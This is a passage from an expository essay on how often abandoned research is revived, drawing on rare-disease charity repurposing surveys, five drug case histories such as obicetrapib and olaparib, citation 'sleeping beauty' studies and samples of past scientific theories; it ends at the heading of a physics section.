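Charities that work on rare diseases report much better results. Nijim, Korsunska and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Disease Drug Repurposing*, identified 698 such non-profits in the United States and surveyed them between September 2021 and January 2022. Of these, 147 took part, and 40 gave details of 94 repurposing projects. The researchers classed 23 projects (24%) as successful and 13 (14%) as abandoned or unsuccessful, which leaves 58 still under way. Of the 36 projects with an outcome, 64% had succeeded.

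These figures aren't comparable with the NCATS ones because both the drugs and the standard for success were different. Nijim and colleagues define repurposing as finding new uses for drugs that are already approved, so most of the drugs had already succeeded at something. Only 5 of the 23 successes were FDA approvals. In the other 18, doctors were prescribing the drug off-label, meaning for a disease that its approval doesn't cover, with a published study to support it and a report from the non-profit that patients benefited. For a rare disease, a description of a few cases could be enough. Doctors can prescribe a drug off-label only if it is on the market for something else, so an experimental drug from the NCATS list couldn't succeed this way. If only approvals count, the non-profits had 5 successes in 94 projects, or about 5% so far.

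The survey probably also makes the non-profits look more successful than they are. The median respondent had about twice the revenue of the median non-respondent ($355,390 against $172,394), and 36% of respondents mentioned repurposing on their websites, compared with 15% of non-respondents. Nijim and colleagues acknowledge that survivorship bias may have affected the results, since a charity that closed after its drug failed could not respond. This bias is stronger in European licensing records, which include only approved medicines. Van den Berg, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Drug Repurposing for Rare Diseases*, found that 13 of the 68 rare-disease medicines licensed in Europe between 2016 and 2020 were repurposed, and that academics had started most of the work. This shows that university researchers can repurpose drugs successfully, but not how often they try and fail.

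The non-profits also started with a disease, whereas NCATS started with a list of available drugs and asked researchers to find diseases for them. The Children's Tumor Foundation, for example, works on neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic condition that causes tumours along the nerves. It paid for the first mouse model to support the idea that blocking an enzyme called MEK would help, and selumetinib, which blocks MEK, eventually became an approved treatment. The Alkaptonuria Society did something similar with nitisinone, an off-patent drug, for the inherited disease alkaptonuria. The leader of another non-profit told the researchers that the group had set out to understand the molecular cause of its disease, not to repurpose a drug, and that when they found the cause, a drug that acted on it already existed.

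Nijim and colleagues also looked at which features of a non-profit correlated with success. Helping to recruit patients into trials had the strongest correlation (0.50, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and projects also tended to get further when the charity had identified more candidate drugs. The researchers warn against reading these correlations as causal, since a promising drug may itself attract patients. But Wegner and colleagues blame unfinished trials partly on recruitment problems, and a charity whose members have the disease is unusually well placed to solve them.

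## Case histories of shelved drugs

In each of the five cases below, a company gave up a drug, and either the drug or the idea behind it later returned. The cases were chosen for that reason, so they add nothing to the revival rates, but they show what can change between a decision to stop and a decision to approve. Obicetrapib got a new owner, olaparib benefited from new evidence, and xanomeline needed a technical fix. Pfizer never restarted its GLP-1 programme, though rivals proved the idea right. Biogen reversed its own decision on aducanumab, but whether it helps patients is still disputed.

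### Obicetrapib: a change of owner

Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) moves cholesterol in the blood from HDL ("good" cholesterol) particles to LDL ("bad" cholesterol) particles. Blocking CETP raises HDL and lowers LDL. Heart disease is more common in people with high LDL or low HDL, so a drug that blocked CETP seemed likely to help. In the mid-1980s, researchers had also described Japanese patients who lacked working CETP and seemed to develop less arterial disease. According to BioPharma Dive, drug companies expected the benefit to come mainly from raising HDL.

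Five of these drugs reached late-stage development, and their owners abandoned all five. The table draws on company announcements and on the history of the class in *Obicetrapib* (Kastelein, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023).

| Drug and company | Stopped | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Effect on heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (Pfizer) | 2006 | +72% | −25% | More deaths |
| Dalcetrapib (Roche) | 2012 | +31% to +40% | Little or none | No benefit |
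| Evacetrapib (Eli Lilly) | 2015 | +133% | −31% | No benefit after 26 months on average |
| Anacetrapib (Merck) | 2017 | +104% | −17% | 9% fewer major coronary events over about 4 years |
| Obicetrapib (Amgen) | 2017 | About +140% to +180% in phase 2 | −33% and −36% in two phase 3 trials | Not yet known |

Torcetrapib was the worst failure. *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoproteins in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports that in a trial of 15,067 patients, 49 people on the drug died of cardiovascular causes, against 35 in the comparison group, and 40 died of other causes, against 20. Roche stopped its trial of dalcetrapib for lack of a clinically meaningful effect (Roche, 2012). Three years later, Eli Lilly stopped its trial of evacetrapib, which had 12,095 patients, for the same reason (*Lilly to Discontinue Development of Evacetrapib for High-Risk Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, 2015).

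These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that raising HDL protects the heart. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL but did not measurably reduce cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib did reduce coronary events, but only by about as much as expected from its effect on LDL, based on earlier statin trials. Kastelein and colleagues accept that the case for blocking CETP now rests on lowering LDL and related particles rather than raising HDL.

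Kastelein and colleagues also argue that the first three drugs each failed for its own reasons. John Kastelein and one of those colleagues, Michael Davidson, run the company that revived obicetrapib, so they have an interest in the argument. It is convincing for torcetrapib, which raised blood pressure and disturbed hormone levels in ways that none of the later drugs did. For evacetrapib, the paper blames a short trial and a laboratory test that showed LDL falling by 31%, when it puts the true drop at 15–18%. The anacetrapib trial gives some support to the point about trial length, though such explanations are easy to think of after a failure. That trial ran for longer, and the benefit grew when researchers followed the patients for another two years or so.

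Merck's decision to stop is the oddest of the five, because its drug had worked. Merck (2017) announced in June that anacetrapib had met the main goal of its outcomes trial. In October, it said it would not apply for approval because the drug's "clinical profile" didn't support an application. Kastelein and colleagues attribute the decision to anacetrapib building up in body fat. The Pharma Letter's *Last hopes for CETP inhibition fade, as Merck finally scraps anacetrapib* (2017) points instead to the modest benefit and competition from cheap statins.

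Amgen had entered the field late. In 2015 it agreed to buy Dezima, a private Dutch company, for obicetrapib, then known as TA-8995. It paid $300 million in cash and promised up to $1.25 billion more if the drug did well, according to CenterWatch. BioPharma Dive reports that Amgen suspended the programme a year later and dropped it soon after Merck's October decision. An investor's press release, Forbion's *NewAmsterdam Pharma acquires Obicetrapib from Amgen* (2020), says only that Amgen stopped "for strategic reasons". Both accounts may be true. Amgen had just launched Repatha, an injected drug that also lowers LDL, and may have seen little need for another LDL drug whose class had already had four failures.

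The people who revived obicetrapib were largely the people who had sold it. Kastelein was Dezima's scientific founder, and Forbion, a Dutch investment firm, was one of its founding investors. Forbion approached Amgen and set up a new company, NewAmsterdam Pharma, which bought the drug back in April 2020. Forbion and the founders initially invested about €20 million. Amgen had ended the programme by withdrawing its money, but the scientists behind it still believed in it.

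The new owners also had little evidence that Amgen had lacked. The main phase 2 trial of obicetrapib, with 364 patients, dated from 2015, and Merck's outcomes trial had reported before Amgen gave up. But the new owners interpreted this record differently. In 2020 Kastelein concluded that CETP inhibitors should not be combined with high-dose statins, because earlier trials had shown an interaction. NewAmsterdam planned to concentrate on patients who couldn't tolerate statins or whose cholesterol stayed too high on them. But the company soon tested obicetrapib on top of high-intensity statins, and LDL fell by up to 51%, so Kastelein's lesson from the earlier failures mattered less than he had thought. NewAmsterdam then planned a phase 3 trial on the strength of that result, according to Fierce Biotech's *NewAmsterdam's Amgen castoff cuts LDL cholesterol in phase 2*.

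Regulators have now accepted that obicetrapib lowers LDL. The drug received its first approval anywhere from the European Commission, which the companies announced on 21 September in *Menarini Group and NewAmsterdam Pharma Receive European Commission Approval for Ubeslo* (2026). The approval covers adults with high cholesterol who can't reach their target on the highest statin dose they tolerate, or who can't take statins at all. The British regulator followed on 26 November. MHRA's *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia* (2026) reports LDL reductions of 36% and 33% compared with placebo in two year-long trials.

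Obicetrapib therefore counts as vindicated for lowering LDL, though there was little doubt about this when Amgen stopped, since the 2015 trial had already found a drop of about 45% from patients' starting levels. The harder question was whether the drug would prevent enough heart attacks to be worth selling, and the approvals don't settle that. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) lists only one benefit, lower LDL. The companies must supply further evidence after approval, including the final results of a trial called PREVAIL, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing.

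PREVAIL began in March 2022 and enrolled more than 9,500 patients with diseased arteries. It compares rates of cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke and procedures to reopen blocked arteries. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) expects interim results in the first quarter of 2027. If the trial doesn't stop early for success, the company expects it to finish by the end of that year.

There are reasons for optimism about PREVAIL. Obicetrapib lowers LDL about twice as much as anacetrapib did, and in BROADWAY, one of the phase 3 trials behind the approvals, patients on the drug had 21% fewer major cardiovascular events over a year. But BROADWAY had only about 2,500 patients, too few to be conclusive. NewAmsterdam Pharma has reported that events in PREVAIL's second year were rarer than expected, which makes a real effect harder to detect. MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy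 as PREVAIL Interim Nears* describes how the company has since widened the main outcome from urgent procedures to all procedures that restore blood flow. The added events make the trial more sensitive, but some of the added procedures will be less serious than a heart attack. For the trial to end early, the drug must also pass a stricter measure that excludes the procedures.

### Olaparib: new evidence about who benefits

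Olaparib blocks PARP, an enzyme involved in one of the ways cells repair their DNA. Tumours with BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutations have already lost another of these ways, so blocking PARP can kill them while doing much less harm to healthy cells. Two teams published laboratory evidence for this in 2005, and soon afterwards AstraZeneca bought the small British company that was developing olaparib.

In December 2011, AstraZeneca announced that it would not take olaparib into phase 3 for ovarian cancer, and it wrote off $285 million. It gave two reasons. In a phase 2 trial of 265 women, the drug had delayed tumour growth, but an interim analysis suggested that the women would not live longer overall. The company had also failed to find a suitable dose for a tablet to replace the 16 capsules that women in the trial had to swallow each day.

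Both obstacles then shrank. Researchers tested more of the women from the same trial for BRCA mutations. Among all patients, the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 8.4 months on olaparib and 4.8 months on placebo. Among those with a mutation, it was 11.2 months on olaparib and 4.3 on placebo. AstraZeneca, which had changed its chief executive in late 2012, also settled on a tablet. It began phase 3 trials in September 2013, 21 months after giving up on the drug.

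Europe and the United States both approved olaparib in December 2014. That June, the FDA's outside advisers had voted 11 to 2 against early approval of the drug for delaying relapse. The FDA instead approved it for women with inherited BRCA mutations who had already had at least three courses of chemotherapy, because tumours shrank in 34% of 137 such patients. Stronger evidence came in 2018 when, in a phase 3 trial, olaparib cut the risk of progression or death by 70% in newly diagnosed women with BRCA mutations.

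Olaparib was therefore vindicated for its original aim, in the patients for whom its inventors' theory predicted the largest effect. AstraZeneca's reason for stopping was still partly right. In the final analysis of the phase 2 trial, women on olaparib lived longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company's mistake was to judge the drug mainly by its average effect in a mixed group. The theory that BRCA patients would benefit most was already six years old, and AstraZeneca's own trial had collected much of the data needed to check it.

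### Xanomeline: a technical fix

Xanomeline stimulates muscarinic receptors, which respond to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Eli Lilly developed it in the 1990s to improve memory in Alzheimer's disease. A six-month trial with 343 patients, published in 1997, found some improvement in cognition at the highest dose and an unexpected drop in hallucinations, delusions and agitation. But these receptors also occur in the gut, the sweat glands and elsewhere, so the drug caused vomiting, sweating and fainting. On the highest dose, 52% of patients stopped treatment because of side effects.

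Lilly shelved xanomeline, although a later study of 20 people with schizophrenia had promising results in 2008. PureTech, a Boston firm that starts biotechnology companies, set up Karuna to revive the drug. The companies' idea was to add trospium, an existing drug for overactive bladder. Trospium blocks muscarinic receptors but hardly enters the brain, so it can prevent many of xanomeline's side effects in the body without cancelling xanomeline's effects in the brain. Karuna licensed xanomeline from Lilly in 2012 for an initial payment of $100,000.

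The combination of xanomeline and trospium reduced schizophrenia symptoms more than placebo in one phase 2 and two phase 3 trials. Bristol Myers Squibb bought its developer, Karuna, for about $14 billion, and the FDA approved the treatment as Cobenfy in September 2024. It was the first schizophrenia drug in decades with a new mechanism.

Xanomeline had been dormant for more than ten years, apart from the small study, and it was vindicated for a different aim from Lilly's original one. The later success doesn't contradict Lilly's judgement that patients would not tolerate xanomeline on its own. Lilly missed the remedy, which was to combine it with trospium. European doctors had been prescribing trospium since before Lilly's Alzheimer's trial, so someone could have tried the combination in the 1990s. When a programme stops because of an obstacle outside its core idea, the people running it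 may be right about the obstacle but wrong to think that nobody will overcome it.

### GLP-1: an idea that rivals proved

Glucagon-like peptide 1, or GLP-1, is a hormone the gut releases after a meal. It prompts the pancreas to produce insulin when blood sugar is high, which makes it an attractive basis for a diabetes drug. In the late 1980s Pfizer paid for early work on such a drug, but ended the programme around 1990. Jeffrey Flier, an endocrinologist who took part and later became dean of Harvard Medical School, has written that early results in people were encouraging, but that Pfizer doubted there was a market for an injected diabetes treatment other than insulin.

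The body also breaks down natural GLP-1 within minutes, which was a serious technical problem. Other researchers solved it in two ways. Exenatide, the first approved drug of this kind, copies a longer-lasting molecule from the saliva of the Gila monster, a venomous lizard. It reached the American market in 2005. Novo Nordisk, a Danish company, attached a fatty acid to a version of the human hormone to keep it in the blood longer. This produced liraglutide, a daily injection approved in Europe in 2009, and later semaglutide, a weekly injection that regulators have approved for both diabetes and obesity.

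Millions of people now inject GLP-1 drugs, so Pfizer was badly wrong about the market. But the case does not fit the definition of a revival, because nobody resumed Pfizer's programme. Academic groups were already working on GLP-1 when Pfizer left, and Novo Nordisk built up its own research in the 1990s. In a survey of abandoned programmes, Pfizer's would count as never retried, even though its central idea was sound.

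Being right about GLP-1 in 1990 didn't guarantee a usable drug. Pfizer would still have needed a way to make the hormone last longer in the body, which was probably hard, since the first GLP-1 drug wasn't approved until 15 years later. In 2025 Pfizer agreed to pay up to about $10 billion for Metsera, which had GLP-1 drugs in trials.

### Aducanumab: a revival without clear vindication

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believe that amyloid helps cause the disease and that removing it should slow patients' decline. Biogen and its partner Eisai tested the drug in two phase 3 trials of identical design, with about 3,300 patients in total. On 21 March 2019 they stopped both trials for futility, meaning that the trials were judged unlikely to succeed based on partial data.

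Seven months later, Biogen announced that it would apply for approval after all. The futility calculation had used data up to December 2018 and assumed that the drug's effect was similar in both trials. With the next three months of data included, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial and slightly faster in the other. Biogen argued that more patients in the first trial had received the full high dose for long enough. Critics replied that the company was explaining away a failed trial with an analysis it had chosen after seeing the results.

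The FDA's outside advisers sided with the critics in November 2020. Ten voted that the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA required Biogen to run another trial to confirm a benefit. The European regulator's committee recommended refusal, and Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, covered the drug only for patients in approved studies. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial before it had shown whether the drug helped patients.

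The FDA approved aducanumab through a procedure that allows proof of benefit to come later, and that proof never came. Its approval would count as vindication on a literal reading, but it is weaker evidence than the other drugs' approvals. There is better evidence for the idea behind the drug, that clearing amyloid slows decline. Lecanemab, another amyloid-clearing antibody from Biogen and Eisai, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months and won full US approval in 2023, although doctors disagree about whether patients would notice an effect of that size.

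Obicetrapib's approval also rests on an indirect measure, LDL, but LDL is a much better one than amyloid. Large trials of statins and other drugs have found that lowering LDL reduces heart attacks by a fairly predictable amount. In 2021, no comparable evidence linked amyloid to memory. But torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter and more patients died, so PREVAIL still matters.

### What changed before each revival

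| Case | Stated reason for stopping | What changed | Dormancy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obicetrapib | Company strategy | Owner | About 2.5 years | Vindicated for lowering LDL; prevention of heart attacks unproven |
| Olaparib | No expected gain in survival; no suitable tablet | Evidence on BRCA patients, plus a tablet | 21 months | Vindicated for its original aim |
| Xanomeline | Side effects | A second drug to block them | More than 10 years | Vindicated for a different aim |
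| Pfizer's GLP-1 programme | Doubts about the market for an injection | Rivals made longer-lasting versions | Never resumed | Idea vindicated for its original aim by others |
| Aducanumab | Predicted failure of the trials | Three more months of data | 7 months | Approved, but benefit never confirmed |

In four of the five cases, the stated reason for shelving the drug did little to undermine the core idea. Patients' trouble tolerating xanomeline was weak evidence on whether stimulating muscarinic receptors could treat psychosis, and Pfizer's market forecast had no bearing on whether GLP-1 lowered blood sugar. Aducanumab is the exception, because the futility analysis was a direct judgement that the drug didn't work. Its vindication is also the weakest of the five. That fits the FDA's record of refused applications, where drugs with efficacy problems were less likely to be approved later,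 but five hand-picked cases can't establish the pattern on their own.

The people who believed most strongly in the idea were also rarely the ones who stopped work on it. Obicetrapib's founders bought it back when they got the chance, and Flier still thought GLP-1 was promising when Pfizer left. None of the five histories begins with an idea's originators concluding that it was wrong, which would be the closest match to a research group declaring its own agenda a failure.

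We also can't tell from these cases how often a new owner or new evidence leads to success, because they leave out drugs that were revived in the same ways and failed, such as dalcetrapib. According to BioPharma Dive, a smaller company, DalCor, took the drug over from Roche and tested it in a genetic subset of heart patients. The argument for reviving it was much like the argument for reviving olaparib. A reanalysis of Roche's failed trial had suggested that these patients benefited, much as the reanalysis of olaparib's trial had picked out women with BRCA mutations. In DalCor's trial of about 6,100 patients, those on the drug had slightly fewer heart attacks and other events, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the trial missed its main goal.

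## Citation records and random samples of past theories

Drug companies have to register their trials. Most researchers leave no list of what they tried, but they do leave papers, and citation databases record how often each one is cited. If hardly anyone cites a paper for ten years and then hundreds of people do, something like a revival has happened. A database search will find such papers whether or not anyone remembers them, so it avoids the survivorship bias of case histories such as obicetrapib's. But a lack of citations shows only that other researchers ignored a paper, not that anyone tried the idea and gave it up.

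These papers are usually called sleeping beauties, a name that comes from van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004). A paper "sleeps" while few others cite it and "awakens" when its citations rise sharply. Van Raan measures research output at Leiden University, and scientists whose work he evaluated often told him that a neglected paper of theirs was ahead of its time. He counted sleeping beauties to find out how often such claims come true.

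### How many neglected papers awaken

Van Raan searched a database of about 20 million articles published since 1980. He defined deep sleep as an average of at most one citation a year, excluding self-citations. Of the database's roughly one million articles from 1988, 48 were in deep sleep for ten years and then received more than 20 citations in the next four. Allowing up to two citations a year during the sleep adds another 311.

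Most of the million articles were never neglected in this sense, so 48 in a million isn't the chance that a neglected paper awakens. Two later studies use a better denominator, counting only papers that had already slept. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) covers physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, and *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) covers medicine. In both, a paper awakens if it averages at least five citations a year after its sleep. The first two rows of the table apply that test over five years and the other three over ten.

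| Field | Length of sleep | Papers that slept | Papers that awakened | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 5 years | 2,051,175 | 2,355 | 1 in 871 |
| Medicine | 5 years | 4,286,654 | 5,247 | 1 in 817 |
| Physics | 10 years | 1,035,533 | 389 | 1 in 2,662 |
| Chemistry | 10 years | 1,168,181 | 265 | 1 in 4,408 |
| Engineering and computer science | 10 years | 1,155,532 | 367 | 1 in 3,149 |

Physics and medicine have similar rates when the same rules are used. The first two rows exclude papers that slept for more than five years before awakening, but including them changes little. Van Raan and Winnink found around 10,000 different medical papers that awakened after 5 to 20 years, which is still only about one in 430.

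Five citations a year is a modest standard. Of the 389 physics papers, only 41 averaged ten citations a year, seven averaged 20 and none averaged 50. Even so, awakening usually marks a change in a paper's standing. Among medical papers from 2000 that awakened after five years, 57% ended up in the most-cited tenth of all medical papers from that year.

The chance of awakening also falls quickly as the sleep gets longer. For medical papers from 1998 to 2002, van Raan and Winnink counted 1,568 that awakened after five years and 194 that awakened after ten, an eightfold drop. The drop was about fourfold for papers from the early 1980s. In physics, with awakening judged over the five years after the sleep, the rate falls from one in 871 after five years to one in 3,111 after ten, a factor of 3.6. The size of the drop varies with field and period, but the chance fell in all three cases. This is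 probably because researchers find the most useful neglected papers first, leaving weaker ones behind. If abandoned programmes behave the same way, each further year without a revival should make revival less likely.

### The beauty coefficient

Van Raan had to choose how long a sleep must last and how many citations end it, and different choices give different counts. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoid these choices by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient *B*. The score compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its citation count in the year it was published to its count in the year it was cited most.

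Let cₜ be the number of citations a paper receives in year t after publication, and let tₘ be the year in which it receives the most. The height of the line in year t is

ℓₜ = c₀ + t × (cₜₘ − c₀) / tₘ

and the coefficient adds up how far the paper falls short of the line each year, divided by that year's citations, or by 1 if it had none:

*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = tₘ

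Take a paper with no citations for 19 years and 40 in year 20. The line rises by 40/20 = 2 citations a year, so its height in year t is 2t. The paper has no citations in years 0 to 19, so it falls short by the full 2t each year, and the divisor is 1. In year 20 it meets the line and adds nothing. The total is

*B* = 2 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 2 × 190 = 380

Because of the division, early citations lower the score sharply. If the same paper had received four citations in each of years 1 to 19, its coefficient would be only 76. A paper whose citations rise along the line scores 0, and one that gets most of its citations early can score below 0.

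Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22.4 million papers in the natural and social sciences, published from 1900 on. A score of 380 would put the example among the top 1,000, where the cut-off is about 318. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, which awakened in 2002. The measure is still used, for example in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), which applies it to papers that open new areas of research.

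The scores form a continuum: most papers have low scores, fewer have high ones, and no gap separates sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* also calls these papers more common than one might expect, though it gives van Raan's rate as about 0.01% of all papers. The two descriptions are compatible because mild delays are common and extreme ones are rare, so the number of sleeping beauties depends on the cutoff used.

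A high score doesn't require much recognition, either. A paper with no citations for 19 years and four in year 20 scores 38, which is enough for the top 1%. The distribution also covers only 22.4 million of the 35.2 million papers in the full database, leaving out about 36%, including all those that were never cited.

In *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, Burrell (2005) raised the possibility that some awakenings are just luck. Among millions of papers, a few will by chance go uncited for years and then attract a burst of citations. Ke and colleagues tested a version of this idea by randomly shuffling the citations among physics papers, keeping each paper's total and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest coefficient in the shuffled data was 30, whereas a real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. This kind of chance can't produce the extreme cases, but it could account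 for many of the mild ones.

### Who awakens them

The researchers who rediscover a neglected paper usually work in another field. Ke and colleagues found that for about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. For instance, sociologists and others made little use of Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group for about 30 years, until two network scientists used his data to test a method for finding communities in networks. Others then adopted the data as a standard test.

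A 1958 recipe by William Hummers and Richard Offeman for making graphite oxide is second on the list. Its citations surged in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, because graphite oxide is a convenient starting material for making graphene. The recipe had worked all along, but few people had needed it. Work that succeeds in this way is usually vindicated for an aim other than its original one, as Viagra was.

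Sometimes the later researcher hasn't read the neglected paper. The most extreme case in van Raan's first search was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that extends Einstein's account of gravity. It went uncited for ten years. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski independently found the same phenomenon, and a colleague then remembered Romans's paper, probably because both men had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara. Polchinski's citation brought attention to the paper, but his own work would have gone ahead without it. This was a rediscovery rather than a revival, and the two look the same in citation counts.

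### Ignored is not the same as abandoned

A group that declares its agenda a failure has usually worked on it for years and learned something about why it doesn't work. Nobody has learned anything comparable about a paper that people merely overlooked, and its authors may still believe in it, as the scientists who spoke to van Raan did. The rates in the table are good evidence against a claim that an ignored paper will one day be famous. They are weak evidence about declared failures, and it isn't clear whether they overstate or understate the chance that such work will be revived.

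The revival rates in citation records may be too low to apply to abandoned research programmes, because most neglected papers were never promising. Van Raan told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that the great majority of unnoticed papers will stay unnoticed because they aren't interesting. An agenda that attracted funders and several years of work has already passed a test that most of these papers would fail. The rates may instead be too high, because a paper can get five citations a year without being proved right. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them, borrow a method or acknowledge a predecessor.

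Few citations don't always mean neglect. The 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete, is 14th on the list of Ke and colleagues, with an awakening in 1994. But Niels Bohr published a reply within months, and physicists argued about the paper for decades. Industry may also use work that academics overlook. Van Raan and Winnink found that patents cited 663 of the 5,247 medical papers that awakened after five years. Patents had cited 313 of those 663 within five years of publication, when academics still rarely cited them.

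The low rates fit the view that neglected geniuses are rare. Shalizi (2006), in *The Nobel Prize Winner as Neglected Genius*, writes that the story of the scientist too far ahead of his time "simply doesn't happen all that often in real life". His post is about an exception, Lars Onsager, who won the 1968 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Onsager's private notes from the 1940s contained the essentials of at least four results on turbulence that others published decades later. He had described his ideas to leading experts, one of whom called them "somewhat 'screwy'". Shalizi thinks that discouragement, perfectionism and many other projects kept him from publishing.

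A reader of the post replied that such neglect happens too often, and listed Mendel, Wegener and the discoverers of the bacterium that causes stomach ulcers, among others. Lists like this have survivorship bias. Citation counts also miss unpublished work, which includes most of Onsager's work on turbulence.

### Topics that faded and returned

A research agenda is more like a topic than a single paper, so it would be more useful to know how often whole topics die out and return. Neglected papers may gain recognition in groups. Ke and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring physics papers belonged to a small number of topics, and that papers on the same topic had very similar citation histories. They suggest that a premature topic can fail to attract interest even when the authors working on it are already famous.

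*The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph* (2026) links centuries of mathematical papers by subject and keyword, and includes a search for ideas that declined and then reappeared. Its example is logic, where later activity included fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, and new links with computer science. It presents these patterns as starting points for historians. A fall in the number of papers can show that interest moved elsewhere, but someone would still have to read the papers to learn whether anyone had given up on the ideas and whether the later work took up the same ones.

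Eugene Garfield, who created the first large citation index for science, began writing about delayed recognition decades before van Raan. *Forsaking your own* (2025) finds that this work was itself recognized late, and that the subject returned to prominence in 2004, when van Raan renamed it. The catchier name presumably helped, though databases were also far larger by then.

It is easier to see who returns to dormant work in scientific software, because a public log records every change and its author. *Beyond the Grave* (2026) examined scientific programs that developers stopped updating and later resumed. Among the revivals it classified, new contributors triggered 60 and returning original maintainers triggered 22. The most common identifiable trigger, with 125 cases, was a technical need such as compatibility with other software. These counts cover only revived programs, so they don't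 show how likely a dormant program is to be revived. They do suggest that obicetrapib, a drug its own founders bought back, may not be typical, although restarting a program takes far less money than restarting a drug.

### Random samples of scientific theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes an argument called the pessimistic induction, which holds that scientists abandoned past theories that had made successful predictions, so they will probably abandon today's theories too. Its supporters usually cite a list that the philosopher Larry Laudan published in 1981, with entries such as phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory that scientists still accept, one could find half a dozen that they have abandoned.

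Laudan picked his examples to make a point, so they can't show how often past theories were rejected. In *The Pessimistic Induction*, Mizrahi (2012) argued that the reasoning is fallacious. He also drew random samples of 40 theories and 40 scientific laws, and found that scientists still accepted far more of them than they had rejected. The philosopher Brad Wray called the samples too preliminary to settle the matter, and Mizrahi responded with a further test.

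In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched three Oxford reference works (a dictionary of physics, a dictionary of chemistry and a companion to the history of science) for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He drew 40 entries at random from the 1,046 results and classed 32 (80%) as accepted, five (12.5%) as debated and three (7.5%) as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis). The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the abandoned share runs from about 2% to 20%, but even 20% is far from a majority.

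The choice of books is a more serious problem than the sample size. A dictionary of physics explains the physics people now use, so it will leave out most of what they have discarded. Mizrahi points out that the dictionaries do have entries on phlogiston and other dead theories, and that the companion covers the whole period since the Renaissance. But these are the famous failures, and a theory that three people worked on for five years and then dropped will appear in none of the books. Most abandoned research agendas are more like that theory than like phlogiston.

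Mizrahi's classification is also open to dispute. Many of the entries, such as "enzyme", "atom" and "oxidation", name things or processes rather than theories that could have competed with others. He counts jumping genes as debated, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. He lists epigenesis as abandoned, but biologists now accept its basic claim that an embryo forms its organs step by step instead of growing from a complete miniature.

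Two further samples, from journal articles that use the word "posit", are weaker evidence still. Mizrahi found 32 ideas in current use among 50 search results from the life sciences, and 42 among 50 from physics. He compares these numbers with the 12 entries on Laudan's list, but the length of that list doesn't measure how many ideas have failed. The articles also all date from 1982 or later, and mostly discuss ideas their authors considered current.

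The age of the theories matters here, as age did for drugs. Mizrahi cites Ludwig Fahrbach's estimate that scientists did half of all scientific work in the last 15 to 20 years, and that every theory on Laudan's list was rejected more than a century ago, during the first 5% of all scientific work. Fahrbach argues that these early failures are a poor guide to modern science. But if most theories are recent, many haven't yet had time to fail.

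Ruhmkorff's *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* raises a different objection to inferring future failures from past ones. Theories that answer the same question compete, so the failure of one should raise our confidence in the rest, even though the true theory may not be among them. Ruhmkorff illustrates this with an urn of 100 balls, one of them red. The red ball stands for the true theory, and there is a 10% chance that it leaked out before anyone started drawing. After 90 white balls are drawn, the chance that the red ball was missing from the start has risen to 53%, but the chance that any particular remaining ball is red has also risen, from 0.9% to 4.7%. By the same logic, an abandoned idea becomes more likely to be right as its rivals fail, provided that its proponents dropped it without refuting it. Ruhmkorff doubts that the urn is a good model of science, because scientists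 rarely have a full list of candidate theories in advance.

Even with better sampling, these figures would measure how often scientists give up theories, not how often they return to them. A theory that scientists dropped and later took up again would be counted as accepted, just like one that never lost support. But if 7.5% of the 1,046 entries are abandoned theories, a historian could still check how many of those roughly 78 had come back by a later edition. That would give a revival rate for theories well known enough to have an entry in a reference book.

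## Physics approaches that were given up, and what became of them

Physicists don't have to register a theory before they work on it or report that they have dropped it, and there is no known list of abandoned physics programmes. The few famous cases aren't enough to calculate a revival rate.

Physicists gave up on each of the four programmes in this section for a different reason: a calculation, a rival's success, a gap in performance, and failed attempts to repeat an experiment. We can check how well each reason predicted what came next.

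### Quantum field theory and the strong force

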